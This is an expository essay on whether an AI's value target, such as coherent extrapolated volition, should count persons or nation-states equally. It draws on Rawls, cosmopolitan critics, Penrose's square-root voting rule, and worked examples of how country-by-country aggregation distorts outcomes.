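# Persons or nation-states as the units of equal inclusion in an AI's values

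## What it means to count persons or states equally in an AI's values

A value target is the description of what developers build an AI to pursue or respect. For an AI powerful enough to shape how everyone lives, one long-standing proposal is that it should act on the values of all humanity rather than those of its makers. "All humanity" could mean some eight billion persons, each with the same weight. It could also mean the 193 member states of the United Nations, weighted either equally or by population. Tuvalu has about 9,400 people and India about 1.48 billion, so the choice makes a large difference to both. The kind of thing that a rule counts, here a person or a state, is its unit of inclusion.

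### Extrapolated volition and CEV

The best-known target of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

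A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed, more reflective and acquainted with more arguments. Working it out takes more steps in harder cases. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His actual motive is hatred, but he also firmly hopes to outgrow hatred one day. The Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so Fred's extrapolated volition is to leave Steve alone.

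CEV extends this to every living human and has the AI act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would not want to be killed by an AI pursuing a pointless goal, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent those deaths and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

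In Yudkowsky's sketch, everyone starts with equal weight, but a person's influence on the outcome also depends on how strong and clear their preference is and how many others share it. This is not quite one person, one vote, since a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it.

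The starting weights can also change. Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that may rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated volitions favour that. He concedes that 80% of humanity might then use the procedure to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he declines to forbid this in advance, because a programmer who writes in the right answers has taken over the decision. If anything, this makes the choice of unit matter more, because whoever has weight at the start also has a say in every later revision.

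### Why every living person has the same weight

Part of Yudkowsky's case is moral. The programmers of a powerful AI are ordinary people with no special claim to a larger vote, and he wants them not to be "jerks" about their position. His test involves a man called Dennis, who thinks that he should own the world and complains that CEV is unfair to him. Anyone who advises the programmers about this complaint must leave his own name out of the advice, so he cannot recommend that the world go to himself, and he has no reason to recommend that it go to Dennis. Arbital applies the same standard to milder cases. Builders who extrapolate only their friends' volitions are jerks to everyone else, and so are builders who give all of humanity volcano lairs because they think volcano lairs are neat.

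Yudkowsky's other reason is strategic. He wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. In his 2004 thought experiment, al-Qaeda programmers are competent enough to build such a system and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew working on the same project. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. The best advice he might take is to include the whole world, and if that is good advice for him, they should follow it too.

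Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument's scope is narrow. It works among projects that already doubt their own wisdom and would rather not start a fight, but it does nothing about a Dennis. He also admits that he does not know whether the cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

Arbital also suggests that people might accept a procedure for combining values before anyone knows its result, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can more easily agree to settle it by experiment before the result is in. If Alice then asks Carol to back Alice's values over Bob's, Carol will want to know why her own are left out, so including everybody becomes the obvious place to stop. A commenter on the same page doubts that equal weight is a natural point of agreement at all.

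CEV counts only living humans, so the dead and other animals have no weight of their own. Arbital's reply is that if most people would, on reflection, want to give weight to the dead or to chimpanzees, their extrapolated volitions can add it. A defender of counting persons could make the same argument about states, since a procedure that starts from persons can give nations a standing of their own if people would want that on reflection.

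The problem with this reply, as Arbital recognises, is that it would equally justify extrapolating only the builders and leaving it to their volitions to bring in the rest of humanity. The fairness argument rules this out because living people can object to their exclusion and will have to live in the future that the AI shapes. Arbital therefore gives full weight to young children and to uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, neither of whom can vote for or against anything.

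States play little part in this. Yudkowsky remarks that the starting rules will not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. He expects that when the AI looks for agreement, hostilities between peoples will cancel out and goodwill toward everyone, like Gandhi's, will add up. These expectations are about individual minds, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if the parties were Germany and France.

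### The same question for other targets

CEV is one target among several, and the question of units arises whether or not one accepts it. Arbital itself calls CEV far too hard for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, assumes that the first project to build artificial general intelligence will have to choose a constitution or model specification, a written statement of how the system should behave. If that text is to reflect many people's values, its drafters need to know whose values to include and how much weight to give each.

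Companies already give people and countries different weights when they train current language models, though not deliberately. They pay annotators to compare pairs of responses, fit a scoring function to those comparisons, and train the model to produce responses that the function predicts people will prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this method combines conflicting judgments into a single objective, while treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. How much weight a country's people receive therefore depends on whom the company hires.

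Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find collective choices of this sort at every stage of AI development, from data collection to the behaviour of the finished system. They note that different groups may deserve different weights, and propose that the public set them democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers. That is reasonable, but somebody would still have to decide whether the council's seats go to persons or to states.

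### Three rules and one formula

One formula covers the rules that count states. Let n be a state's population and w its weight:

w = n^a

The exponent a determines how much a state's population affects its weight. Under the equal-state rule, a = 0 and every state has a weight of 1. Under the population-scaled rule, a = 1 and weight is proportional to population. The square-root rule, with a = 1/2, falls between them. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946 to even out the voting power of citizens in large and small countries. A state's share is its weight divided by the sum of all states' weights.

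Dividing a state's weight by its population, n, gives a weight per person of n^(a − 1). A person in that state therefore has (349.0 million / n)^(1 − a) times the weight of an American. This relative weight is always 1 under the population-scaled rule. Under the equal-state rule, it is the American population divided by the other state's, and under the square-root rule, it is the square root of that ratio.

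The person rule gives every living person the same weight and counts each person's own values directly. A country's people get the same total weight under the population-scaled rule (a = 1), but there the state supplies the values. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 60 million hold one view and 40 million hold the opposite. The person rule counts both views, at 60 and 40 million, and the 40 million can add their weight to that of like-minded people abroad. Under the population-scaled rule, the country enters as a state with a weight of 100 million. If it takes a bloc position, a single position that carries all of its weight, the view of the 40 million gets no weight. The state could instead divide its weight among its people's views in proportion to how many hold each, which would match the outcome of the person rule, but the formula doesn't require this.

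The table applies the formula to the 193 UN members, using 2026 population figures from the statistics site Worldometer. The rows for the European Union and Africa add up the separate weights of the member states.

| State or group | Population (millions) | Share, a = 0 | Share, a = 1/2 | Share, a = 1 | Weight per person (American = 1), a = 0 | Same, a = 1/2 | Same, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
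| India | 1,476.6 | 0.52% | 4.6% | 17.9% | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1 |
| China | 1,412.9 | 0.52% | 4.5% | 17.1% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| United States | 349.0 | 0.52% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 242.4 | 0.52% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0094 | 0.52% | 0.012% | 0.00011% | 37,000 | 193 | 1 |
| 27 EU states | 447.9 | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.4% | 21 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 54 African states | 1,583.1 | 28.0% | 28.8% | 19.2% | 12 | 2.8 | 1 |

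India and China together have 1% of the weight under the equal-state rule and 35% under the population-scaled rule. The United States' share also grows, about eightfold, but reaches just a quarter of China's. The EU's share falls at each step. Africa's share hardly changes between a = 0 and a = 1/2, then falls by a third.

Most states are small, so most have an interest in being counted equally. The average UN member has 42.8 million people, and only 37 of the 193 are above that average. The other 156 would have a larger share under the equal-state rule than under the population-scaled rule (a = 1). Nearly all states would also have a larger share under the square-root rule than under the population-scaled one. The square-root rule would reduce the shares of only the sixteen states with more than about 98 million people, from India down to Vietnam.

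A rule that counts states also needs a list of states. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, puts the 2026 world population at 8,300.7 million, about 47 million more than the total for the UN members it lists. Its figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Taiwan accounts for 23 million of the difference and Palestine for 5.7 million. Much of the remainder lives in places such as Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, which the table lists separately from the states they belong to. A real agreement could easily count these people with those states. Taiwan and Palestine are harder because governments disagree about whether they are states. A rule that counts persons includes everyone there without settling that question.

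In arguing against one country, one vote, Forethought says that around 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. A country reaches that multiple if its population is below 3.49 million, a hundredth of the American population. On Worldometer's figures, 63 UN members qualify, the largest being Uruguay at 3.38 million. The count reaches about 100 only if it includes dependent territories such as Puerto Rico, Greenland and the Falkland Islands. The 100 least populous UN members, of which Togo is the largest, all have at least 35 times the American voting power per person. Fewer states still would presumably reach 100 times in the coalition of democracies that Forethought has in mind, since many of them might never join.

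The objection still holds after the correction. Those 63 states have about 71 million people, roughly the population of the United Kingdom. The equal-state rule would give them 33% of the weight, although they have only 0.9% of the people in UN member states.

### Who counts, who reports and who signs

"Weight per person" is an average, so the figure of 37,000 for Tuvalu does not mean that each Tuvaluan has 37,000 times an American's influence on the AI. If Tuvalu's government alone states the country's position, a Tuvaluan who disagrees with it has no influence. What a rule does for a person depends on whose values count, who reports those values, and who signs the agreement, and these can be different people or institutions.

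In CEV, a two-year-old counts as fully as a head of government, though she can't reliably report her considered values and has no say in whether the project goes ahead. The AI itself would work out what each person values, which Yudkowsky imagines it doing from a readout of the person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind. Until something like that is possible, people's values would have to be reported by others, such as pollsters, elected representatives or governments, all of whom can misrepresent people by mistake or on purpose.

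A signatory is a party whose consent an agreement needs, and that consent can matter a great deal even when the signatory's own values get no extra weight. Arbital's editors, for example, worry that most of humanity might, even on reflection, endorse something monstrous, such as owning artificial minds as slaves. They propose counting every living person equally in the main extrapolation, then giving the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result, weighted by contribution. The contributors cannot edit the outcome in detail, but rejecting it leads to a fallback version that leaves out the parts of people's volitions that disregard everyone else.

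Governments could sign a treaty to count persons equally without having any part in reporting what anyone values. States could also be the units, with each state's position decided by a referendum of its citizens.

Forethought proposes giving the member countries of an AI project fixed, unequal voting weights in how the project is run. It rejects both one person, one vote and one country, one vote. These weights don't determine whose values go into the AI, but in practice they may strongly influence it, because Forethought expects the project's governing board, by default, to have the final say on the AI's constitution. A board of governments could write equal weight for persons into that constitution and later remove it.

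China's 17.1% under a = 1 could therefore represent the values of 1.41 billion people, which an AI or a survey collected from each person individually, whether or not the Chinese government signed the treaty. It could also represent a single document from that government.

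## The moral case for persons and the moral case for peoples

Political philosophers were arguing about whether to give equal standing to persons or to peoples long before anyone asked whose values an AI should act on. They mostly argued about what rich countries owe to poor ones, and much of the debate is a response to the American philosopher John Rawls, who gave equal standing to persons within a country but to peoples in relations between countries. Critics who give it to persons in both cases call their view cosmopolitan.

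### The argument for persons

Cosmopolitans start from the fact that it is persons who suffer or live well. A country can grow rich while most of its people stay hungry. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, defines "normative individualism" as the view that only the interests of individual human beings should count in settling moral questions. On this view nations can still matter a great deal, but only because of what they do for people.

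The other premise is that nobody earns their place of birth. Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, remarks that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, but being born a Mexican rather than a US citizen matters enormously. He thinks this difference is as arbitrary as one of sex, skin colour or parents' wealth, so those who benefit from it owe the others a justification. The equal-state rule would add another such difference, since a Tuvaluan would have, on average, 37,000 times as much weight in the AI's values as an American because of a border.

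Cosmopolitans turn these premises into a procedure by borrowing from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines parties who choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". Each party represents a citizen but doesn't know that citizen's class, talents or religion, so nobody can choose principles that favour their own position. Rawls calls this the original position and applies it to one society at a time. Charles Beitz, Pogge and others proposed a global version, in which the parties represent everyone on Earth and don't know anyone's nationality. In 2000 Andrew Kuper argued along these lines that a law of persons should replace Rawls's law of peoples.

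Parties in a global original position would probably reject the equal-state rule. About four-fifths of humanity lives in the 37 states with above-average populations, and all of those people would have less weight under that rule than under the person rule. But the parties might not be content with the person rule either. Rawls's parties worry most about the worst position they could end up in, and one of the worst is to belong to a tiny people whose way of life everyone else is willing to sacrifice. An equal vote does little to protect someone in that position, so the parties might also want guarantees that no majority can override.

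### Rawls's second original position

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes a people from a state. A liberal people has a reasonably just constitutional government that answers to it, "common sympathies" that make its members want to live under the same government, and a willingness to offer other peoples fair terms and keep to them. A state in the traditional sense claims a right to go to war for its own interests and a right to do as it likes with its own population, and Rawls denies peoples both rights.

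Rawls begins with the domestic original position, in which each liberal society settles its own principles of justice. Representatives of the liberal peoples then meet in a second original position. They know that their societies are liberal democracies, but not how large, populous, strong or rich they are. Each representative tries to protect their people's independence, territory, free institutions and well-being. They also want other peoples to recognise their own as an equal, a desire Rawls treats as part of a people's self-respect.

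The representatives consider only eight principles, which Rawls takes from international law and practice, and they debate only how to interpret them. Under these principles, peoples are free and independent, and are equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and within limits, honour human rights, and help peoples whose circumstances prevent a just or decent government. Utilitarianism, which would maximise total or average welfare, is not a candidate. Rawls argues that no people would agree in advance to bear hardships whenever another people stood to gain more.

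He then repeats the exercise for peoples he calls "decent". A decent people is not liberal. One religion may dominate its government, which may bar followers of other religions from certain offices. But a decent people is peaceful, secures basic human rights such as subsistence and freedom from slavery, consults every group in society, and has officials who sincerely and reasonably believe that its law serves the common good. Rawls argues that its representatives would accept the same eight principles. He excludes "outlaw states", societies too burdened by circumstances to be well ordered, and benevolent absolutisms, which honour human rights but give their members no meaningful say in politics.

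Rawls's main argument against starting with persons is that a global original position would give everyone the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy, so liberal governments would have to aim at reshaping every nonliberal society. That assumes only liberal societies are acceptable, which he thinks nobody has shown. He adds that contempt for decent peoples would cause resentment and might stifle their own reforms, and that it is good for individuals to belong to a particular culture and share in its public life. Some object that a society has no claim to equal treatment if it treats its own members unequally. Rawls replies that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical.

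None of this amounts to the equal-state rule. Many of the 193 UN members would presumably fail Rawls's tests. He expects the larger peoples among those that passed to contribute more to common institutions and receive proportionately more from them.

Still, his veil of ignorance gives some support to equal weights if we apply it to the UN's members. A state's average share is 1/193 under both the equal-state and the population-scaled rule, but 156 of the 193 would get a larger share under the equal-state rule. A cautious representative who doesn't know the size of her own people would therefore choose that rule. A cautious representative of a randomly chosen person would choose the population-scaled rule, for the reason given above. We therefore can't use the original position to decide which unit to use, because its result depends on whom we put in it.

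### What the two sides reply

Pogge first objects that it is unclear what a people is. He asks whether the Kurds, the Maori and the Sami are peoples, and whether someone can belong to more than one. In practice, as *Critical Notice of John Rawls The Law of Peoples* points out, Rawls treats peoples as roughly the same as existing states. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, objects that Rawls's rules suit a world that no longer exists and neglect conflicts between groups inside a state. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Rawls to defend counting states, because the equal-state rule would give 9,400 Tuvaluans a full share and tens of millions of Kurds no share as Kurds.

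Pogge also thinks Rawls never defends the asymmetry between his domestic theory, where only the interests of individuals count, and his international theory, where they don't count at all. Yet both liberal and decent peoples care about the well-being of their members. Pogge argues that if their representatives gave that well-being even a little weight, they would prefer global economic rules that reduce inequality.

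Rawls's best reply is about responsibility. He imagines two countries that start with equal wealth and populations. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls finds it unacceptable to tax it for the benefit of the second, which chose freely and may be content. Pogge accepts that a self-governing people should bear more of the consequences of its decisions than outsiders do, but not that it should bear them all, because some of those affected had no part in the decision, such as later generations or people at the bottom of a decent hierarchy.

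Rawls gives the clearest test of how the two cases differ. Suppose two societies are both internally just, but the worst-off people in one are worse off than the worst-off in the other. Some redistribution would help them while leaving both societies just. Rawls says that a cosmopolitan would prefer the redistribution, while the Law of Peoples is indifferent. An AI that followed only Rawls's principles would likewise have no reason to choose whichever of two futures was better for the poorest person alive, as long as every people was well ordered in both. That seems a strong reason not to make those principles an AI's entire value target, though Rawls wrote them for a different purpose, to guide the foreign policy of liberal peoples.

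Respect for decent peoples raises another problem. In *War and Global Public Reason*, Williams argues that Rawls's approach requires neutrality on whether persons have equal basic worth, since some decent societies deny that they do. According to Williams, this neutrality makes it impossible to judge whether the harm done in a war is proportionate. An AI under the same restriction would have trouble with any choice that helps some people and harms others.

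Rawls's worry about forcing liberalism on everyone is easier to answer, because parties who represent persons could still decide to let different peoples live under different institutions. Hinsch (2001) argues more generally that independent states, bound by treaties, could follow principles of justice that apply directly to persons. Under Pogge's proposed global resources tax, for example, states would sign and administer a scheme meant to help persons. Each people would keep control of its oil and minerals but pay a tax on what it extracted, and the money would go toward ending poverty, usually through the governments of the poorest societies.

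### Sovereign equality and a people of 400,000

The UN Charter supports the case for equal states independently of Rawls. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and the Charter also names the self-determination of peoples among its purposes. Sovereign equality means that no state is legally subject to another's authority because it is smaller. It doesn't guarantee equal influence, which the UN's own voting rules don't always provide. But a powerful AI would act within every country at once, so a small state could lose its independence without being invaded. A defender of the equal-state rule can argue that an equal share in the AI's values is the closest available substitute for that independence.

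The moral case for peoples can also start from individuals. The course notes *Global Justice* (2003) read Rawls as holding that a person's sense of self-worth depends partly on whether other peoples respect their own. If so, a rule that gives Icelanders almost no weight because there are so few of them does some harm to each Icelander.

Consider a people of 400,000, roughly Iceland's population, with its own state. Its language and fishing villages will disappear unless the AI protects them. Under the person rule its members together have 0.005% of the weight. Under the equal-state rule their state has 0.52%, or 107 times as much. (The square-root rule would give it about 0.08%.)

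If the rest of the world wants the fishing grounds for something else and a majority decides, the small people loses under every one of these rules. Under the equal-state rule, it loses by 192 states to one. Equal weight therefore does not protect a people against a united majority, and those who defend it as such a protection are asking for a veto or a right.

The two rules can give different results if the strength of preferences matters, as it does in CEV. Suppose everyone else mildly favours taking the fishing grounds. Under the person rule, the 400,000 would have to care about 21,000 times as strongly as the average outsider to prevail. Under the equal-state rule, the factor is 192. If the only opponent is a neighbouring country of 80 million and everyone else is indifferent, the factor is 200 under the person rule and 1 under the equal-state rule. So the equal-state rule helps small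 peoples most in disputes with a few large neighbours, which are perhaps the disputes they have most reason to fear.

Giving every nation-state equal weight does not help a people of 400,000 that has no state. If every person has equal weight instead, its members together have 0.005% of the total, wherever the borders are.

### Whether a state has a volition to extrapolate

The equal-state rule gives each state an equal share in determining the AI's values, so each state needs something to contribute. If the target is extrapolated volition, that would be the state's own volition, and it is not obvious that a state has one.

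Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, because they are organised to form coherent beliefs and goals and to act on them. But a group can't always get coherent views by taking a majority vote on each question. Suppose a country's citizens all agree that schools should teach in the national language if, and only if, the language must survive and it needs such teaching to survive. A third of the citizens accept both conditions, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Majority votes would then accept each condition but reject teaching in the language.

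| Group | The language must survive | Teaching in it is needed | Schools should teach in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities accept each of the two reasons but reject the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the state needs another procedure, such as voting only on the reasons or only on the conclusion, and these two produce opposite policies. So the state's "volition" depends on its procedures as well as on what its citizens think.

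Extrapolation makes this worse. We could inform every citizen, give them time to reflect and then apply the state's existing procedures, but more reflective citizens might want different procedures, or might not want a separate state at all. Rawls says that if Belgium and the Netherlands considered uniting, each country should decide by an election after thorough public discussion. So even he turns to a people's members when its existence is at stake. The alternative is to extrapolate the institution itself, but a traditional state seeks power, prestige and wealth, and more knowledge might only make it better at getting them.

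Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, notes that Rawls treats societies as moral agents with interests of their own. But Rawls holds that a liberal society, as such, has no comprehensive conception of the good, or full view of what makes life worth living. Only its citizens and their associations have one. A value target based on the interests of liberal peoples would therefore cover security, independence and self-respect, but would leave out most of what people hope an AI would help them achieve.

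Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, argues that groups and individuals are different kinds of thing, so an AI that does what a group wants may be bad for the individuals in it. His argument is a reason not to treat a state as one very large person. It also counts against CEV, even with persons rather than states as the unit, because humanity is a group too. The person rule does avoid adding a second layer of groups between individuals and the result. List and Pettit's position fits this fairly well, since they accept that groups can be agents but think that what we owe such agents should depend on the interests of individuals.

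### National attachments as personal values

Perhaps nations need no weight of their own because the volitions of people who love their country already include that love, as Arbital says would be true of people who care about animals. Yudkowsky adds that those who care about animals would have to use some of their negotiating strength to protect them, but a small, determined minority should be enough because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals. He thinks it fair that this minority has to use its strength this way, because the programmers have no reason to favour its concerns over other people's.

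The answer works well for attachments that many people share. If most of the more than a billion Indians and more than a billion Chinese want their country and culture to continue, that wish has great weight under the person rule. Small peoples can benefit too. Someone in Brazil may never think about Iceland but still favour a general rule that every people may keep its language and customs, because the rule also protects Brazil. If most people would want such a rule on reflection, Iceland's 400,000 people don't need anyone to care about them in particular. CEV's higher bar for acting than for refraining also helps them, at least against harm that the AI itself would do.

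The difficulty comes when a people's survival takes substantial resources and matters only to that people. A language that the young are abandoning needs teachers, films and software, and protecting it might mean keeping others away from land or fishing grounds. A general wish to let every people live in peace may not extend to these measures. The 400,000 would then have to use much of their small influence to survive as a people, while nobody has to use any to keep Mandarin alive. Equal weight per person therefore leaves them with less influence over everything else they want. The philosopher Will Kymlicka made a similar argument about indigenous minorities in Canada.

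The comparison with animals also fails here. A small people may have no defenders but itself, and its opponents may have much to gain, whereas animals have defenders in every country and most other people have little to gain by opposing them.

Letting small groups with very strong preferences prevail more often is risky. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Cederborg to a bargaining scheme in which each party's fallback is a random chance of becoming dictator. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, the others might concede the entire future to avoid a 1% chance of that hell. A rule that gives more weight to stronger preferences can't easily favor the fishing villagers without also favoring those people.

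A protected right is safer because it can cover a people's language and territory without giving anyone more influence over the rest of the world. The moral case for peoples supports such a right better than it supports 0.52% of the weight on every question an AI might face. Persons could adopt the right for the reasons that parties in a global original position would have, but they might not.

Even then, some of the 400,000 may prefer to give up the language and move to the city. A state that takes a single position for the whole group would still use these people's weight to keep the language alive.

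## What is lost when values are combined country by country

Any rule that counts states combines values in two stages. First, each country turns its people's values into the state's contribution. Then a second procedure combines the states' contributions into a value target. The person rule skips the first stage and combines eight billion people's contributions directly. Some governments would report dishonestly, but the first stage can lose a good deal of information about people's values even if every state reports honestly and is weighted exactly by population.

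### Three countries and two options

Suppose three countries have to decide whether an AI will let parents design their children's genes (option A) or prevent it (option B). Country X has 100 million people, 52% of whom favour A. Country Y has 40 million people and Country Z has 30 million, and only 10% in each favour A.

Under the person rule, A has 59 million supporters (52 + 4 + 3) and B has 111 million, so B wins by 65% to 35%. If the three states take bloc positions with equal weight, B wins by two states to one. If the bloc positions are instead weighted under the population-scaled rule, X has 59% of the weight, so A wins even though 65% of the people want B.

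The rule that ignores population chooses what most people favour here, and the rule that takes account of it does not, but only because of the numbers in this example. If 90% of X favoured A, and 52% of Y and of Z favoured B, equal states would choose B by two to one although 73% of all the people favoured A, and the population-scaled rule would choose A. In both cases, the rule that fails does so because it treats almost evenly divided countries as if they were unanimous.

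The table gives A's share of the weight in the original example. In the last column, each state instead divides its weight among its people's views.

| Rule | A's share, bloc positions | A's share, proportional division |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-state | 33% | 24% |
| Square-root | 46% | 29% |
| Population-scaled | 59% | 35% |
| Person rule (no states) | – | 35% |

Bloc positions also let a small shift in opinion change the result sharply. If just over 2 million people in X, 1.2% of everyone involved, changed their minds, A's share under the population-scaled rule would fall from 59% to zero. The 63 million supporters of B in Y and Z cannot raise B's share any further, because their states already back B.

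Combining values country by country can select an option that most people do not support. Under the population-scaled rule, an option can win with the support of little more than a quarter of humanity, if they form bare majorities in states that hold just over half the weight. Under the equal-state rule, it needs 97 of the UN's 193 members. The 97 least populous have at most about 410 million people, so bare majorities in all of them would be no more than 2.5% of the world's population. Neither rule prevents these outcomes, though real opinions would rarely be distributed this way.

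### Dividing a state's weight

Proportional division avoids the loss inside countries. If w is a state's weight and p is the fraction of its people who favour A, A's share of the total is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Under the population-scaled rule, w is the state's population and p is the share of its people who favour A, so wp is the number who favour A. Adding these numbers across states counts all of A's supporters, so the result must match the person rule wherever the borders lie. Here it is 59 million out of 170 million, or about 35%. Under the equal-state rule, the same formula gives the plain average of the three national percentages, which is 24%. Dividing each state's weight according to its people's views does not correct the unequal weight given to people in different countries.

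The match with the person rule depends on the second stage simply adding up weight. It would fail if A also needed the backing of most states, because each state's backing would then be counted separately. It could also fail if the strength of preferences matters, as it does in CEV, because proportional division counts only how many people hold each view. The 48% of X who oppose A may feel much more strongly than the 52% who want it, but a report that X divides 52 to 48 leaves that out.

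Suppose that 8% of the people in every country want to live without AI and want the AI to leave room for that. They would number about 660 million, almost twice the population of the United States. If each state's whole weight goes to its majority's view, theirs gets no weight under any of the rules that count states, because they are a minority everywhere. If each state's weight is divided in proportion to its people's views, theirs gets 8% under every one of those rules, because 8% of each state's weight adds up to 8% of the total. For a group spread this evenly, the result depends only on how each state's weight is divided, not on how much weight the state has.

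If the same 660 million people lived together in one country, the population-scaled rule would give them their full 8% as a bloc. Bloc positions therefore favour people who live in the same country as others who share their values, at the expense of groups scattered across the world, such as pacifists. A state could reduce this effect by making its bloc position a compromise. X might propose allowing gene editing only to prevent disease, which would give its 48% part of what they want. But a minority of 8% has little bargaining power in its own country, and it can't combine with the 8% in a neighbouring one.

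A country's majority has a reason to prefer that the country's weight be counted as a bloc. Suppose country X has 100 million people, of whom 52 million favor A and 48 million oppose it. If X divides its weight proportionally, it adds a net 4 million to A's side. As a bloc, it adds 100 million, 25 times as much. The majority in every country has the same incentive, and a country that divides its weight while others do not mostly weakens its own majority's side. In American presidential elections, all but two states give the statewide winner all their electoral votes. Proportional division would probably need an agreement that bound all states at once.

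### Penrose's square root

Penrose proposed the square-root rule as a way to choose weights that treat people as equally as possible when their states take bloc positions. He proposed it while people were debating how to design a successor to the League of Nations, and it has since become the usual benchmark for studies of the EU's voting weights.

Penrose asked how likely it is that one person's vote decides the result. Take a country with an odd number of voters, n, each of whom votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin. A voter is decisive if the other n − 1 split exactly evenly. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of these are two-two splits, so the chance is 37.5%. For larger n, a standard approximation gives

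chance of being decisive ≈ √(2 / (πn))

If everyone else votes at random between two options, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million voters and about 1 in 6,300 in a country of 25 million. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore halves each voter's chance rather than quartering it.

To affect the final outcome, a voter has to be decisive at home and the voter's country has to be decisive among the states. If one country has four times as many voters as another, each of its voters is half as likely to be decisive at home, so the country should be decisive twice as often to give every voter the same overall chance. In general, a country's chance of being decisive should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters.

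Strictly, the square-root rule applies to voting power, which can differ from voting weight. Maaser and Napel (2005), in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, give the example of three delegates with weights of 47, 43 and 10. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have the same power. The difference usually shrinks when there are many states and none is very large, and applying the rule to weights relies on this.

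Counting each state's margin of support gives the same result and shows more directly what a bloc position throws away. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, point out that a delegate who follows the national majority acts for the majority and against the minority. The delegate's net support is only the margin between them. In the example, the margins are 4 million for A in X, 32 million for B in Y and 24 million for B in Z. If the states' weights were equal to these margins, B would win by 52 million, the same as when we count persons (111 million minus 59 million).

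Margins change from one question to the next, though, and the weights have to be fixed in advance. Kirsch and Langner show that if countries vote independently of one another, giving each country a fixed weight equal to its expected margin brings the combined result as close as possible, on average, to the popular vote. If a country's n voters each decide by coin toss, its expected margin is about √(2n/π), which is again proportional to the square root of the number of voters.

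For a country of 100 million people who vote by coin flip, that formula predicts a typical margin of about 8,000 votes. The 52–48 result in X, which most people would call close, has a margin of 4 million. Real voters read the same newspapers and live under the same governments, so their votes are far more correlated than coin flips. Maaser and Napel note that empirical studies of elections have failed to confirm the closeness that the square-root rule predicts.

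### When a country's people lean the same way

*On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) gives each country a "collective bias" on each question. A powerful church might tilt a country's opinion on abortion but have no effect on its views about speed limits. Each voter still tosses a coin, but the bias makes it unfair. In a large country, the margin is roughly the bias times the population. If the typical bias is the same in large and small countries, the expected margin is proportional to population, and so is the best weight, which gives the population-scaled rule (a = 1).

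Voters might also copy one another. Kirsch models this with equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. The square-root rule still holds if voters influence one another weakly. If their influence is above a certain threshold, the country as a whole leans toward one side, and the best weights become proportional to population. Exactly at the threshold, the exponent a is 3/4.

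Most choices about an AI's values would not be yes-or-no questions. People might disagree about how much risk it should accept, or how much it should spend on other animals. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2018) extends the analysis to choices along a scale. Each person has a preferred point, and each country's delegate takes the position of the country's median voter, the person with equal numbers on either side. The assembly then chooses the weighted median of the delegates' positions, which no alternative can beat in a majority vote.

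They prove that, as the number of countries grows, a delegate's chance of deciding the outcome becomes proportional to

w × f(M)

The model assumes that every country's position varies around the same median, M. The density f(M) measures how often this delegate's position falls very close to M. When many countries vote, the outcome nearly always lands close to M, so a delegate far from M almost never decides it. Among the delegates close to M, those with more weight decide it more often.

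In a country of n people, each person has a 1/n chance of being the median voter. A person's chance of determining the final outcome is therefore proportional to w × f(M) / n. To make this chance equal for everyone, w has to be proportional to n / f(M).

If everyone's views are independent draws from the same distribution, the median of a large country varies less than that of a small one. With four times as many people, it varies half as much, so f(M) is twice as high. In general, f(M) is proportional to √n, so the egalitarian weight is proportional to n/√n = √n. The large country's delegate is already near the centre more often, so its weight doesn't need to rise in full proportion to population.

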